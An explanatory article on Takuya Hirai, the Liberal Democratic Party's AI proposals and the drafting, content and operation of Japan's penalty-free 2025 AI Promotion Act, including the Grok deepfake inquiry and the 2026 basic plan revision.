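# Takuya Hirai, the Liberal Democratic Party and Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025

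## Takuya Hirai and the LDP's AI policy team

The AI Promotion Act is Japan's first law devoted to artificial intelligence (AI). Its full title (人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律) describes it as a law to promote the development and use of AI-related technology, according to the English version in the Justice Ministry's database, Japanese Law Translation (2025). The Diet, Japan's parliament, passed it on 28 May 2025, and most of it took effect on 4 June, according to the Prime Minister's Office summary *AI法の概要*. The act sets up an AI headquarters under the prime minister and requires a national AI plan, but contains no penalties. It followed two years of proposals from the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), which led the government at the time. Takuya Hirai, an LDP legislator and former digital minister, chaired the party's digital policy body in 2024, when a team inside that body was pressing for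 AI legislation. Other legislators led the team, so its papers are poor evidence of Hirai's own views.

### How a party proposal becomes a cabinet bill

Most Japanese laws begin as bills that the cabinet submits to the Diet. When the LDP governs, its legislators can shape such a bill before ministry officials write it and again before the cabinet adopts it.

The early work happens in the party's Policy Research Council, which has a division for each area of government and special bodies for subjects that cut across them. One of these special bodies is the Headquarters for the Promotion of a Digital Society (the "LDP digital headquarters"), a group of legislators, not a government office. According to the party's *デジタル・ニッポン２０２３* (*Digital Nippon 2023*), it grew out of a 2001 party committee on internet policy, and it and its predecessors have published annual proposals titled "Digital Nippon"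 since 2010.

The appendix to the next year's edition, the LDP's *デジタル・ニッポン 2024* (*Digital Nippon 2024*), lists twelve meetings that the headquarters held between 28 February and 24 April 2024, most at about eight in the morning. Legislators heard from the Digital Agency (the ministry-level body for digital government), the privacy regulator, the business federation Keidanren, and companies including Rakuten, Mercari and the machinery maker Komatsu. After such hearings, the party takes its finished proposals to ministers. The Digital Agency reported in *We received a proposal on "Digital Nippon 2025"* (2025) that Masaaki Taira, then digital minister, received that year's edition on 20 May 2025. It covered data strategy, the use of AI and digital skills. The handover came eight days before the Diet passed the AI Promotion Act, far too late to influence its drafting.

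Officials draft cabinet bills. The Cabinet Office, which coordinates policy across ministries, drafted the AI bill through its secretariat for science, technology and innovation. The secretariat explained its draft in January 2025 to the Cabinet Legislation Bureau, which checks cabinet bills for legal soundness. The Cabinet Office's briefing paper, *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律案（仮称）* (2025), opens with the characteristics of AI and the case for a separate law, then goes through the bill article by article.

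The party has a second chance to influence a bill when it reviews the draft. By long custom, officials take the draft to the LDP division for its subject, then to the leadership of the Policy Research Council, and finally to the party's General Council. The cabinet normally adopts a bill only after the General Council has agreed, and LDP legislators are then expected to vote for it. In May 2024 the heads of fourteen policy divisions, including those for cabinet affairs, justice, and economy and industry, were standing officers of the digital headquarters. Those who helped make a digital proposal could therefore review it again as a bill in the divisions they ran. The cabinet approved the AI bill in February 2025 and sent it to the Diet.

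The LDP's favourite example of its proposals' influence is the Digital Agency. The party proposed it in June 2020, the Diet passed the necessary laws in May 2021, and the agency opened that September. *Digital Nippon 2023* also lists three bills that party members drafted between 2018 and 2020. None became law, but the paper credits them with leading the way to later government laws on online procedures and benefit payments. These are the party's own claims about its influence, and a proposal does not necessarily cause the policy that follows it. Still, the party proposed a fairly specific idea fifteen months before the agency opened, which is some evidence of influence.

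There are two accounts of the AI act's origins. In *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (*AI White Paper 2.0*, 2026), the LDP wrote that the legal framework it had raised became the act. According to the Cabinet Office's minutes, *第14回 ＡＩ戦略会議 議事要旨* (2025), the science minister, Minoru Kiuchi, told the AI Strategy Council, the government's panel of outside experts, on 2 June 2025 that the bill built on an interim report experts had completed that February. The accounts are compatible, since a party can put a law on the agenda and experts can then decide much of its content.

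### Hirai's posts

Hirai comes from Takamatsu, on the island of Shikoku, and ran a family-owned broadcaster there before entering the lower house in 2000. He was involved with "Digital Nippon" from the start. In a March 2019 essay, *Disruptive なイノベーションが起きる国へ* ("Towards a country where disruptive innovation happens"), he wrote that he had compiled the proposals almost every year from 2010 to 2018 as chair of the party's special committee on IT strategy.

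In 2018–19 Hirai was minister for IT and for science and technology, and was also responsible for intellectual property, space and the promotion of Japanese culture abroad. He became Japan's first digital minister on 1 September 2021, the month the Digital Agency opened, and Karen Makishima succeeded him on 4 October. His influence on digital policy owes more to his years of party work before and after that post than to his five weeks in it.

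By 21 May 2024, the date of *Digital Nippon 2024*, Hirai was chair of the LDP digital headquarters. Taira was one of two acting chairs, and Makishima also held a senior post. The public record is less complete for the following year. The Digital Agency's notice of the May 2025 handover names Taira as the recipient but no one from the party's side, so it does not show whether Hirai was still chair or whether he attended.

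### The Social Principles of 2019, and soft law

The best-known AI document from Hirai's time as science minister is the *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI*, which the government adopted in March 2019. One of its seven non-binding principles is that AI should serve people and respect their rights. The others cover education, privacy, security, fair competition, innovation, and fairness with accountability and transparency.

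Hirai's link to the document is that he was science minister when the Cabinet Office published it. This is not evidence that he shaped the wording of its principles, and an expert council did the preparatory work. One council member was the law professor Susumu Hirano. His lecture slides, *AI法案とAI制度研究会* (2025), show that he later also sat on the AI System Study Group, the government panel that considered from August 2024 whether Japan needed an AI law. Hirai's essay of that same month discusses AI start-ups but does not mention the principles.

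The principles outlasted his term. When the upper house considered the AI bill in 2025, a committee attached a supplementary resolution (*附帯決議*), a non-binding statement on how the government should apply a law. Under its first item, AI research and use should follow the 2019 principles and never harm human dignity.

Documents of this kind are soft law, meaning guidance that a government expects people to follow but does not enforce. Hard law imposes binding duties backed by sanctions. Japan has mostly governed AI by soft law, and *Norms in New Technological Domains*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives several reasons. Statutes are rigid and slow to change, Japanese law makes it hard to regulate a technology before harm has appeared, and the Japanese public worries less than Western publics about where AI may lead. The paper also says that guidelines often fail to reach small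 and medium-sized firms and that people with bad intentions ignore them. It suggests that soft law may work in Japan because most businesses there accept government norms without compulsion.

The Cabinet Office's summary of the bill (*AI法案 概要*) cited a 2023 survey by the accounting firm KPMG in which 77% of Japanese respondents thought AI needed regulation, against 67% in the United States and 65% in Germany. Only 13% of the Japanese respondents thought existing rules were enough to make AI safe to use. The survey does not refute the CSIS account of public attitudes, since people can be unworried about AI taking over the world and still want rules for the AI they use at work. But the findings make it difficult to attribute Japan's light rules to a lack of public demand for stricter ones.

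### Taira, Shiozaki and the AI team

The group that wrote the LDP's AI proposals was first called the Project Team on the Evolution and Implementation of AIs (the "LDP AI team"). According to the party's *AI ホワイトペーパー 2024* (*AI White Paper 2024*), the team saw the importance of generative AI (systems that produce text or images) as soon as ChatGPT drew attention in late 2022. It published its first white paper in April 2023. It was one of five project teams that the digital headquarters set up that year, an arrangement the headquarters had not tried before. The other teams covered disaster response, web3 (services built on blockchains), digital skills and security.

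In May 2024, Taira chaired both the AI team and the web3 team. Hirai was not among the AI team's eleven officers at the time, but he headed the body to which all the teams belonged. The party later combined the two subjects in a single AI and web3 Subcommittee. The subcommittee appears under that name, still within the digital headquarters, on an LDP proposal of 19 December 2025 to strengthen Japan's AI Safety Institute (*ＡＩＳＩの機能強化に係る緊急提言*).

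Taira then served as digital minister from 1 October 2024 to 21 October 2025, a period that covers the bill's final drafting, submission and passage. This put someone who had helped write the party's AI policy in the cabinet, though the bill came from the Cabinet Office, not his agency. Hideto Kawasaki, a junior officer of the AI team in 2024, also joined the government and attended the June 2025 meeting of the AI Strategy Council as a parliamentary vice-minister for internal affairs.

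Some outside experts also had links to both the party and the government. The summary of the LDP AI team's first white paper, *AI ホワイトペーパー（要旨）* (2023), quoted Yutaka Matsuo, a professor at the University of Tokyo, on the likely effect of language models on almost all office work. By February 2025 Matsuo chaired both the government's AI Strategy Council and its AI System Study Group, as the minutes of their joint meeting (*合同会議 議事要旨*, 2025) show. Such links make it harder to trace the act to the party, because where a party paper and a government report agree, one may have followed the other, or both may have drawn on the same experts.

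*Japan not seeking domestic AI replacement of US foundation models* (2026), by Jeyup Kwaak, a reporter for the regulatory news service MLex, describes Akihisa Shiozaki, a senior LDP legislator, as an architect of the party's AI policy. Shiozaki is not among the AI team's officers in the May 2024 list, so the leading figures were not the same throughout. On 15 January 2026 he said that Japan was not trying to compete head-on with general-purpose American models such as GPT and Claude, but wanted local models, trained for particular uses, to work alongside them within a framework of regulation.

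### What Hirai has said about AI and rules

Two texts under Hirai's own name bear on the subject, and they are five years apart.

The earlier text is the essay of 28 March 2019, which Hirai wrote for the business news site NewsPicks while he was a minister. He complained that Japan was too slow to produce innovations that disrupt whole industries. He argued that a government should first decide what future society it wants, then ask what technology and rules would bring it about. He called this "future pull", in contrast to the "present push" of extending what already exists. On this view, a government designs rules alongside technology to reach a goal. Hirai did not discuss what should happen when a technology causes harm.

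Hirai wrote that information reaching a politician through the ministries has been filtered and may be biased. As party chair he had therefore questioned people in the field directly, and as minister he formalized the practice. From October 2018, entrepreneurs, investors and researchers in AI, biotechnology, quantum technology and space presented their ideas to him in person, with the relevant officials in the room. He named the sessions "Pitch to the Minister", after a practice he had heard of in Estonia, and took them to Fukuoka, Osaka, Nagoya and elsewhere. There was soon a waiting list. The sessions avoid the ministries' filter but introduce a different bias, because people who are building a technology tend to know more about the rules that obstruct them than about the people a product might hurt.

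The later text is Hirai's one-page foreword to *Digital Nippon 2024*, dated 21 May 2024. Japan had by then fallen to 32nd in a world ranking of digital competitiveness. Hirai saw this as an opportunity, because a country that is a lap behind can learn from the mistakes of those in front. He called his approach *deji-dō*, a "digital way" named on the pattern of *jūdō*, and said it should be kind to people and leave nobody behind. He added that runners who start too fast do not last. The foreword covers generative AI in half a sentence, which says that Japan was steadily preparing the ground for web3 and generative AI.

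Hirai was alarmed at Japan's slowness in the 2019 text but found some merit in it in the 2024 one. He favoured promoting new technology in both. The only danger he raised in the foreword was widening inequality "like the West and China", which he wanted Japan to avoid. That remark, which concerns the effects of digitalisation and not the European Union's rules for AI, is the closest he came in either text to commenting on Europe.

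The body of *Digital Nippon 2024* goes further on regulation. The headquarters wrote that rules should manage risk without intimidating innovative businesses, and that separating regulators from the regulated shuts the regulated out of making the rules. It preferred what it called agile governance, in which companies, users and officials keep revising the rules together. Hirai chaired the headquarters and presumably agreed with the text, but it is a collective document and he signed only the foreword.

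Neither of the signed texts mentions an AI law, penalties or the EU AI Act. The essay predates the European Commission's 2021 proposal for its act. The foreword came three months after the LDP AI team outlined a bill with duties for developers of the most advanced AI, and on the same day that EU governments gave their act final approval, so Hirai could have discussed either there. But the foreword is a single page introducing a volume about data strategy, and the omission is weak evidence of his views. His position on the AI Promotion Act's lack of penalties is unclear from these two texts.

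## From the LDP's proposals to the government bill

The government's bill of February 2025 followed the LDP's proposals for a central AI body and a national plan. It left out the binding duties that the party's white paper of April 2024 had proposed for developers of the riskiest models. Those duties were already missing from the government's draft report by December 2024.

### The first white paper

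In its first white paper, in April 2023, the LDP AI team asked for a new national strategy, a central body to direct AI policy, stronger foundations for developing AI, and an examination of legal regulation. This list comes from the LDP's summary a year later, when it also called the paper the "Big Bang" of Japanese AI. The party asked the government to study regulation but did not ask it to pass a particular law.

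The government set up the AI Strategy Council the following month. According to CSIS, the council soon published a summary of issues that focused on the risks of generative AI but still relied on voluntary efforts by businesses. In June the council told two ministries to merge their AI guidelines, and they issued the merged version in April 2024 as the AI Guidelines for Business.

The party counts the council among its achievements, and the timing supports that claim. But the government also had its own reasons to organise its AI policy quickly, as it was preparing to lead G7 talks on AI. Japan hosted the G7 summit in Hiroshima that May. The summit led to the Hiroshima AI Process, in which the G7 countries agreed principles for AI and a code of conduct for developers of advanced systems.

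The AI team held 33 meetings between 10 April 2023 and 21 March 2024, the first with Sam Altman of OpenAI. On 31 January 2024 Naoto Ikegai, a law professor at Hitotsubashi University, briefed it on European and American information law. Cabinet Office officials spoke at the same meeting about AI regulation abroad. Two weeks later Ikegai returned with a proposal for a law.

### The February 2024 concept paper

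Ikegai and four lawyers, including Keiji Tonomura and Atsushi Okada, presented the proposal on 16 February 2024. Their slides, *責任あるAIの推進のための法的ガバナンスに関する素案* ("Draft on legal governance to promote responsible AI", 2024), outline a "Basic Law for Promoting Responsible AI". The five signed as volunteers from the AI team's working group, so the proposal was not yet party policy, though the press treated it almost as if it were. In *Japan's ruling party pushes for AI legislation within 2024, Nikkei reports*, Reuters reported that the team would draft rules with penalties for developers such as OpenAI.

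The paper argued that Europe, the United States and China were all moving towards hard law for the most capable models, and that Japan would be exposed if it did not. It gave two scenarios. In one, a company from a country outside the Hiroshima AI Process offers a powerful model in Japan, and the government knows nothing about its training data or security. In the other, something goes wrong with an American model, and Japan finds out late because the developer first gives detailed information to the authorities that can compel it.

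The law would have covered only developers that the state designated because of the scale and purpose of their foundation models (large models that can be adapted to many uses). The draft left undecided how to measure scale, whether developers should have to notify the government first, and whether the law should cover only models used in services offered in Japan. *Publishing of a working draft* (2024), a law firm's newsletter from the Atsumi & Sakai Policy Research Institute, says the law was not intended to cover small models or start-ups.

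Designated developers would have had seven duties:

- to test the safety of AI in especially high-risk areas, both in-house and with outsiders, for instance by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour;
- to share information about risks with other companies and the government;
- to invest in cybersecurity that protects unpublished model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model;
- to have outsiders find and report vulnerabilities;
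- to adopt ways of telling users when generative AI is in use;
- to publish what their AI can and cannot do;
- to promote research on the risks of AI to society.

All seven came from voluntary commitments that leading AI companies had made to the US government in 2023. The list leaves out an eighth, to build AI that helps with society's greatest challenges.

The law would have stated these duties in general terms and left companies or industry bodies to write the detailed standards, an approach called co-regulation. The proposal cited as precedents the technical standards that support EU product law and Japan's law on the transparency of digital platforms.

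Developers would have reported regularly to the state or to a third party such as the AI Safety Institute, a public body set up that same month. The state would have reviewed the reports, published its findings and, in some cases, asked for corrections. After a breach or an incident, it could have demanded further information or inspected the developer's premises. Surcharges and criminal penalties would have backed these rules, but the proposal did not specify the amounts. It was also inconsistent about what would trigger the penalties. The detailed slide mentions breaches of reporting duties and of orders, while the one-page outline refers to duties in general.

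The concept paper proposed legally binding rules, with penalties, for a small group of companies. The Atsumi & Sakai institute pointed out that, unlike the EU's rules, the paper did not propose banning models or services because of their content.

### The 2024 white paper

On 11 April 2024 the LDP published its second white paper, with the goal of making Japan "the world's most AI-friendly country". The party defined this as the country where AI is best understood and easiest to research, develop and use. It presented safety and competitiveness as complementary, and did not want worries about risk to make people hesitate to use AI.

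The LDP wanted to keep to soft law for most AI and to add the "minimum necessary" hard law where the risks were greatest.

The party's support for that law varies between chapters. The opening chapter describes hard law as something to consider, while the chapter on safety calls legal duties on safety and transparency necessary for AI that could endanger the public. The safety chapter then recommends that the government create a minimal legal framework for models with extremely large risks, taking account of the concept paper. It also recommends that the government carefully examine whom the framework should cover and what it should require. The party had therefore accepted binding duties in principle but left their content open. It reprinted the concept paper's outline, which included penalties, as an annex, but did not recommend penalties in its own text.

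The Liberal Democratic Party probably published a 2025 white paper too. Its *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026) mentions "three editions of our white papers" whose ideas had already become policy. The party published the 2023, 2024 and 2026 papers in April or May, and a 2025 edition on the same schedule would have appeared after the bill reached the Diet.

### The government's own inquiry

The government began studying regulation before the concept paper was written. Officials in its AI Strategy Team dated the start of their study to November 2023 in *「AI制度に関する考え方」について* ("On the approach to AI regulation", May 2024). By then, some people had argued that self-regulation might not reduce the risks enough, and that healthy competition might even require regulation.

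The officials sorted businesses by role and by risk. They thought that guidelines were enough for low-risk developers, many of them start-ups and researchers, and that existing laws could deal with medical devices and self-driving cars. They thought the government should examine whether Japan needed a law on internal controls and disclosure for developers of large general-purpose models. If it did, they suggested co-regulation, in which the law would set the basic duties and government and industry would work out the details together at a body such as the AI Safety Institute.

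This is close to the concept paper's design, but a month after the party had recommended such a law, the officials were still asking whether to have one. They also listed difficulties. Compliance costs might make companies hold back, foreign developers might ignore Japanese rules, and a model's size might stop being a good guide to its abilities. Regulators might also come to depend on the companies they regulate, because so few people understand the technology.

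The AI Strategy Council discussed the paper on 22 May 2024. According to the council's minutes (2024), nobody objected to using soft law as far as possible while examining legal rules for high-risk AI. One member expected criticism of this approach, but thought much of it would come from misunderstanding, since "high risk" still had no agreed meaning.

### The expert group's report

The government created the AI System Study Group in July 2024, and it met from August. Its members included people from Keidanren, Fujitsu, the telecoms company NTT and a software trade association, as well as academics, lawyers and a consumer adviser. Three of the five people who wrote the concept paper also sat on the panels that produced the government's plan, Ikegai and Tonomura on the study group and Okada on the AI Strategy Council. The plan did not include the duties the paper had proposed.

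The two panels published their draft in December 2024. In the English version, the *Interim Report (Tentative)*, they wrote that the law should regulate AI only where "voluntary efforts by business operators cannot be expected". They argued that Japanese companies take compliance so seriously that new rules could make them hesitate unnecessarily over research and new services, and that excessive regulation could then damage the country's competitiveness.

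The panels still wanted a law, mainly to organise the government. They wanted a central body with legal authority to request cooperation from ministries, and a strategy or basic plan to set out its measures. They also wanted a legal basis for asking companies, including foreign ones, for information. They thought that even a law without restrictions could discipline companies to some extent by stating their responsibilities clearly. The bill is based on this idea rather than on surcharges and inspections.

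They left open the possibility of later regulation, writing that the government should consider rules according to the risk where AI poses a serious threat to life, property or national security. The summary of the final report, published by the Cabinet Office, likewise recommends further work on legal systems for future risks.

On 26 December the prime minister, Shigeru Ishiba, told ministers to prepare a bill based on the draft and announced an AI headquarters made up of the whole cabinet. The minutes of that meeting, *AI戦略会議（第12回）・AI制度研究会（第6回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2024), also show that panel members were divided. One member asked for strict legal regulation of AI fraud against consumers. Another praised the draft for being considerate of business and asked the government to listen to industry when writing the law.

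A four-week public consultation drew 4,557 comments. About 2,000 individuals sent more than 4,000 of them, and roughly three quarters of the individuals' comments dealt with subjects such as disinformation and regulation. Another 340 came from 38 organisations, many of which asked the government not to make its surveys or any certification scheme excessive. The panels added material on disinformation, labour law and digital skills, but according to the Cabinet Office's minutes, officials told them that the changes did not alter the substance. The panels approved the final report on 4 February 2025, and the bill went to the Diet later that month.

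### What became of each proposal

The table covers the proposals that relate to the bill. Some of the party's other requests, including those on copyright and disinformation, went to separate government reviews.

| Party proposal | What the bill contained | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A new national AI strategy, which the LDP requested in 2023 | A basic plan for the government's AI measures, in the Cabinet Office's outline of the bill | Adopted |
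| A central body to direct AI policy, which the LDP requested in 2023 and wanted to strengthen in 2024 | A headquarters of all ministers under the prime minister, in the Cabinet Office's outline | Adopted |
| Japanese leadership in international AI rules, in the LDP's 2024 paper | A leading role in international cooperation, among the principles in the Cabinet Office's outline | Adopted |
| Seven duties for large developers, in the concept paper; "minimum necessary" duties, in the LDP's 2024 paper | A general principle of transparency, in the Cabinet Office's outline, and government guidelines | Weakened |
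| Regular reports and inspections, in the concept paper | Government research and advice that depend on companies' cooperation, as the final report had recommended | Weakened |
| State designation of large-model developers, in the concept paper | No such category | Dropped |
| Surcharges and criminal penalties, in the concept paper | No penalties | Dropped |

### The party's claim of credit

In May 2026 the Liberal Democratic Party wrote that the "comprehensive legal framework for AI that we proposed" had taken shape as the act. The claim has some basis, since the party was calling for a strategy and a central body nearly two years before the bill. Prime Minister Ishiba also adopted the party's language. At a meeting in December 2024 he said he wanted Japan to be the easiest country in the world in which to research, develop and implement AI, which is almost exactly the party's definition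 of "AI-friendly". Taira, by then digital minister, attributed the "AI-friendly" vision to the team in a written statement to the same meeting.

But the claim does not match the party's 2024 proposal, which asked for a minimal framework for the riskiest models rather than a comprehensive one. The bill did not include that framework. The party also wrote in 2026 that the act had provided a legal basis for establishing the AI Safety Institute, which had opened fifteen months before the Diet passed the act.

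Even the headquarters was a smaller change than it looks. The AI Strategy Council already reported to a body that included every minister and was chaired by the chief cabinet secretary. The bill created a body just for AI, with the prime minister in charge and a basis in law. Officials who knew the existing arrangement could have designed this without the party's help.

Public worry gave the government another reason to legislate. The Cabinet Office justified the bill partly with the KPMG survey of public attitudes, alongside evidence that Japan was falling behind. Private investment in AI in 2023 was about $0.7 billion in Japan, against $67.2 billion in the United States, and only 9% of people in Japan used generative AI, against 46% of Americans. Public worry helps explain why there was a law at all, but not why it was so light, and the bill's emphasis on promotion fits better with the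 lag in investment and use.

The party probably helped put an AI law on the agenda and shape its language. The decision to base the law on coordination and voluntary cooperation is easier to trace to the panels and the officials who supported them.

### Why the binding duties disappeared

The minutes of the meetings in May 2024, December 2024 and February 2025 record no decision to reject the duties and do not mention the concept paper. The panels' written reasoning is the best evidence of what happened.

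The panels' test for regulation, which allowed the law to step in only where voluntary effort could not be expected, probably did the most damage to the concept paper's proposals. The paper had taken its duties from promises that leading developers had already made voluntarily, and such duties are hard to justify under that test. The paper's scenarios showed why voluntary promises might not be enough, since a developer outside the Hiroshima AI Process may have promised nothing, and one inside it may still put other governments first in an emergency. The panels proposed a legal basis for requesting information, which is weaker than a power to compel it.

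The question of whom to designate was also unresolved. The concept paper suggested measures such as the number of parameters in a model. By December the panels had noted that some high-performing models no longer depended on scale, and that Japan would need to reconsider which factors mattered. This made a threshold harder to write but was not a reason to give up on one, since a law could have left it to a regulation that the government updates.

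Business opinion also favoured light regulation. Industry had several seats on the study group, and the organisations that answered the consultation were mostly worried about too much regulation. Taira does not seem to have opposed this approach in public. In his statements to the December and February meetings, he supported balancing innovation with risk and did not ask for binding duties. However, ministers rarely attack their own government's drafts, so these statements are weak evidence of what he said in private.

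The change of policy in Washington came too late to be the main reason the duties were dropped. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had required developers of the largest models to report to the government, and the concept paper cited it as evidence that Japan was being left behind. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the panels' draft of December 2024, which still described Biden's order, already lacked the duties. The panels may have anticipated the change, since Trump had won the election in November, but they did not give it as a reason. After January, anyone who wanted to restore the duties could no longer argue that the United States was also moving towards hard law.

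## What the act sets up and how it works without penalties

The AI Promotion Act lets the government investigate harm from AI and advise the companies involved, but the government cannot fine them or order them to do anything. Most of the act is about promoting AI and getting ministries to work together. In November 2026, the government outlined an amendment that would add penalties, after some companies had failed to cooperate with its inquiries.

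### Passage through the Diet

The lower house considered the bill first, and its Cabinet Committee adopted a supplementary resolution on 24 April 2025. The upper house's Cabinet Committee adopted a longer one on 27 May. The full upper house passed the bill the next day, and the government promulgated the act on 4 June.

Three opposition parties joined the LDP and its coalition partner, Komeito, in voting for the bill in the upper house, according to The Japan News' *Japan's House of Councillors passes AI promotion bill* (2025): the Constitutional Democratic Party, the Japan Innovation Party and the Democratic Party for the People. The coalition had lost its lower house majority in October 2024, so it needed opposition votes to pass the bill there. The newspaper reported a majority vote but gave no count, and it did not name the parties that voted against the bill or give their reasons. The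 committees' resolutions do not record votes on the bill either.

The science minister, Minoru Kiuchi, summarised the Diet's debate for the AI Strategy Council on 2 June. According to the Cabinet Office's minutes, the main subjects he listed were human-centred AI, innovation policy, the use of AI by national and local government, training, and risks such as deepfakes and discrimination; penalties were not among them.

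In the first item of both resolutions, the committees also asked the government to promote research on AI alignment, which they described as making AI operate in line with human ethics, values and purposes. The act does not mention alignment, and the committees attached no budget or deadline to the request.

The committees also prepared for the possibility that voluntary cooperation would fail. The lower house committee asked the government to consider effective measures against businesses that ignore advice on matters of serious risk. The upper house committee asked for similar measures that also covered foreign businesses, and for a system to detect incidents quickly. Both committees wanted the government to consider regulation that became stricter as the risk increased, if new risks emerged that existing laws and guidelines could not handle. But they asked it not to demand too much information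 from companies, and to let those that already report under the Hiroshima AI Process reuse their reports.

The upper house committee added several items on the side effects of AI. It asked for a study of AI's impact on jobs, for data centres to give local residents enough information about problems such as waste heat, and for care to keep efficiency gains from leading too readily to staff cuts.

### Principles and duties

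The official English text, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization* (2025), has 28 articles and supplementary provisions. The act's purpose, under Article 1, is to improve citizens' lives and develop the economy. Article 2 defines AI broadly, as technology that artificially replaces human cognition, inference and judgement, together with the information systems that use it. The act does not classify AI by risk, size or purpose, so the same provisions cover a shop's chatbot and the world's most powerful model.

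Article 3 contains four principles:

- Japan should keep the ability to develop AI and make its AI industry more competitive, partly for reasons of national security.
- Policy should cover every stage from basic research to everyday use.
- Because misuse of AI can lead to crime, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement, the government should ensure transparency and take other necessary measures.
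- Japan should cooperate with other countries and try to lead that cooperation.

An early Cabinet Office outline of the bill, from December 2024, had much the same principles, but its version of the third principle covered only "transparency and appropriateness" and did not name any harms.

The next articles give responsibilities to almost everyone. The national government must make AI policy and use AI in its own work. Universities and research institutes should "endeavor" to develop AI and train specialists, and citizens should "endeavor" to understand it.

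Article 7 uses stronger wording for businesses. It applies to anyone who develops or provides products or services that use AI, and to any company that uses AI in its business. They should endeavour to use AI to become more efficient and create new industries, and they "must cooperate" with government measures. This is the closest the act comes to regulating companies. But the act does not define cooperation or set any consequence for refusing, so in practice the duty depends on companies' best efforts.

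### Guidelines and investigations

Article 13, one of two articles that deal with risk, requires the government to write guidelines for the appropriate development and use of AI, in line with international norms. Like Japan's earlier AI guidelines, these are soft law.

Article 16 requires the government to collect information on AI trends in Japan and abroad, analyse cases in which the misuse of AI has infringed people's rights, and consider how to respond. Based on the results, it must give guidance, advice and information to companies and others, or take "other necessary measures".

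The last phrase is broadly worded, but it does not create a power to punish. Article 16 does not provide for orders, inspections or fines, and officials cannot impose them without a basis in law. Japan's Administrative Procedure Act also forbids officials from treating someone unfavourably for declining to follow administrative guidance.

The Japan News reported that the government could disclose the names of companies that use generative AI for unscrupulous activities, though the act does not mention naming companies. The Cabinet Office's *Outline of the Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization* lists "announcement to business operators and citizens" beside guidance and advice, so the government probably regards naming as a way of providing information under Article 16. For a company with a reputation to protect in Japan, being named may be the most serious threat under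 the act.

### The headquarters, the plan and the review clause

Articles 19 to 28 create the AI Strategic Headquarters, a cabinet-wide body under the prime minister. The chief cabinet secretary and the minister for AI strategy are its deputy chairs, and the Cabinet Office does the administrative work.

The headquarters drafts the AI Basic Plan, promotes it and coordinates policy across ministries. Article 25 allows it to request documents, explanations and other help from ministries, local governments and public corporations. It can also ask anyone else to cooperate, including private companies, if it considers this "particularly necessary", but it cannot compel a company to answer.

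Under Article 18, the plan must set out the government's basic policy on AI and the measures it will take. The prime minister submits the headquarters' draft to the cabinet and publishes the plan once the cabinet has agreed. The act does not require particular targets or spending, or set a schedule for revising the plan. The provisions on the headquarters and the plan took effect on 1 September 2025, which brought the whole act into force.

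A supplementary provision requires the government to review how the act is working, in light of international trends and social and economic change, and to take any measures it finds necessary. The provision sets no date for the review, but the government was considering changes within about a year of the act's passage.

### An example: Grok in January 2026

Grok is an AI chatbot built into the social network X, and both belong to Elon Musk. In January 2026 it drew worldwide criticism because people were using it to make sexualised images of real women and children. Japan's response shows how far the government can go under the act in such a case.

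1. **Someone suffers harm.** Turning a photograph of a real person into a sexual image without consent is the sort of misuse that Article 16 covers.
2. **The government investigates.** Japan opened an inquiry into Grok, according to The Vibes' *Japan launches probe into X's AI service Grok over inappropriate image concerns* (2026), which drew on a Reuters report.
3. **Officials ask the company for information.** The company has a duty to cooperate under Article 7. But the act sets no deadline for a reply and gives officials no right to enter its offices or take its records.
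4. **The government gives guidance.** Kimi Onoda, the minister for AI strategy, said that the government had asked X to make improvements immediately.
5. **The company does not comply.** On 16 January Onoda said that X had not replied. The government can then repeat its request, publish what it has found and warn the public, but it cannot use the act to fine X, suspend Grok or order changes to it.

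The government could not enforce a request whether it was formally using Article 16 or simply asking. Kwaak (2026) reported in *Japan rebukes X over Grok sexual deepfake images, promises action* that Japan threatened to take "all possible measures" against X, but any measure that could force the company to act would have to come from another law.

Police can use existing criminal law against people who make or spread illegal images, and victims can sue for damages. The lower house committee had already asked for strict enforcement of existing laws against deepfake pornography, especially when it involves children, and for more requests to website operators to remove illegal material. These remedies work best against the person who made or shared an image. It is harder to judge whether the company that supplied the tool is liable, and the government is still studying who should be responsible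 when AI infringes someone's rights.

X announced on 14 January that it had stopped all its users from using Grok to edit images of real people into revealing clothing, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). That was two days before Onoda's remarks, and regulators in several other countries had already acted. Japan's request may have added to the pressure, but the case is poor evidence that guidance works by itself.

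X was probably not the only company to test the limits of the act. In November 2026, a Cabinet Office working group wrote that some businesses had not cooperated with investigations under Article 16, the news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun reported in *AI法見直しの骨子案* ("Draft outline for revising the AI act", 2026). The group did not identify the businesses or the investigations.

### The guideline and the first plan

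Prime Minister Ishiba set the timetable in June 2025. He wanted the headquarters and a panel of experts in place by autumn, and a guideline and a basic plan by winter. The government met these deadlines, though Sanae Takaichi replaced Ishiba before the end of the year.

On 12 September 2025 the headquarters set up a council of ministries and an expert panel. The panel met a week later, with Yutaka Matsuo again as chair. The Cabinet Office's record of the meeting lists executives from Sony, NEC and the start-up Sakana AI among the members, along with the director of the AI Safety Institute. Naoto Ikegai and Atsushi Okada, who co-wrote the 2024 concept paper, were also members.

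On 19 December, the headquarters adopted the guideline required by Article 13. A Cabinet Office draft outline of the guideline took its principles from international norms and the 2019 *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI*, and recommended that precautions match the level of risk. Developers and businesses were to manage AI risks across the whole organisation, make their systems safe enough, be transparent and keep services running. The draft also gave tasks to government, and citizens were to use AI responsibly and learn enough to use it properly.

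The cabinet adopted the first AI Basic Plan on 23 December. Its theme was "trustworthy AI", which the government presented as a way to deal with a shrinking population, weak domestic investment and stagnant wages. The government wanted people to try AI and intended to lead by example, with a generative AI service called GENAI for 180,000 government employees. Ministries could do this without new powers over companies.

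The government started planning a revision of the plan before the cabinet had adopted it. On 19 December Takaichi told Onoda to expand the plan by the following summer with investment targets, institutional reforms, training and a data strategy, according to a Cabinet Office discussion paper of April 2026. Working groups met on these subjects in February and March.

### The July 2026 revision

The government revised the plan after about six months because of the spread of agentic AI, systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. The Cabinet Office's *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026) says that all organisations should rethink their work on the assumption that AI will be part of it. The government planned to concentrate on "vertical AI", built for a particular field with data from that field, and "physical AI", which controls robots, vehicles and other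 machines.

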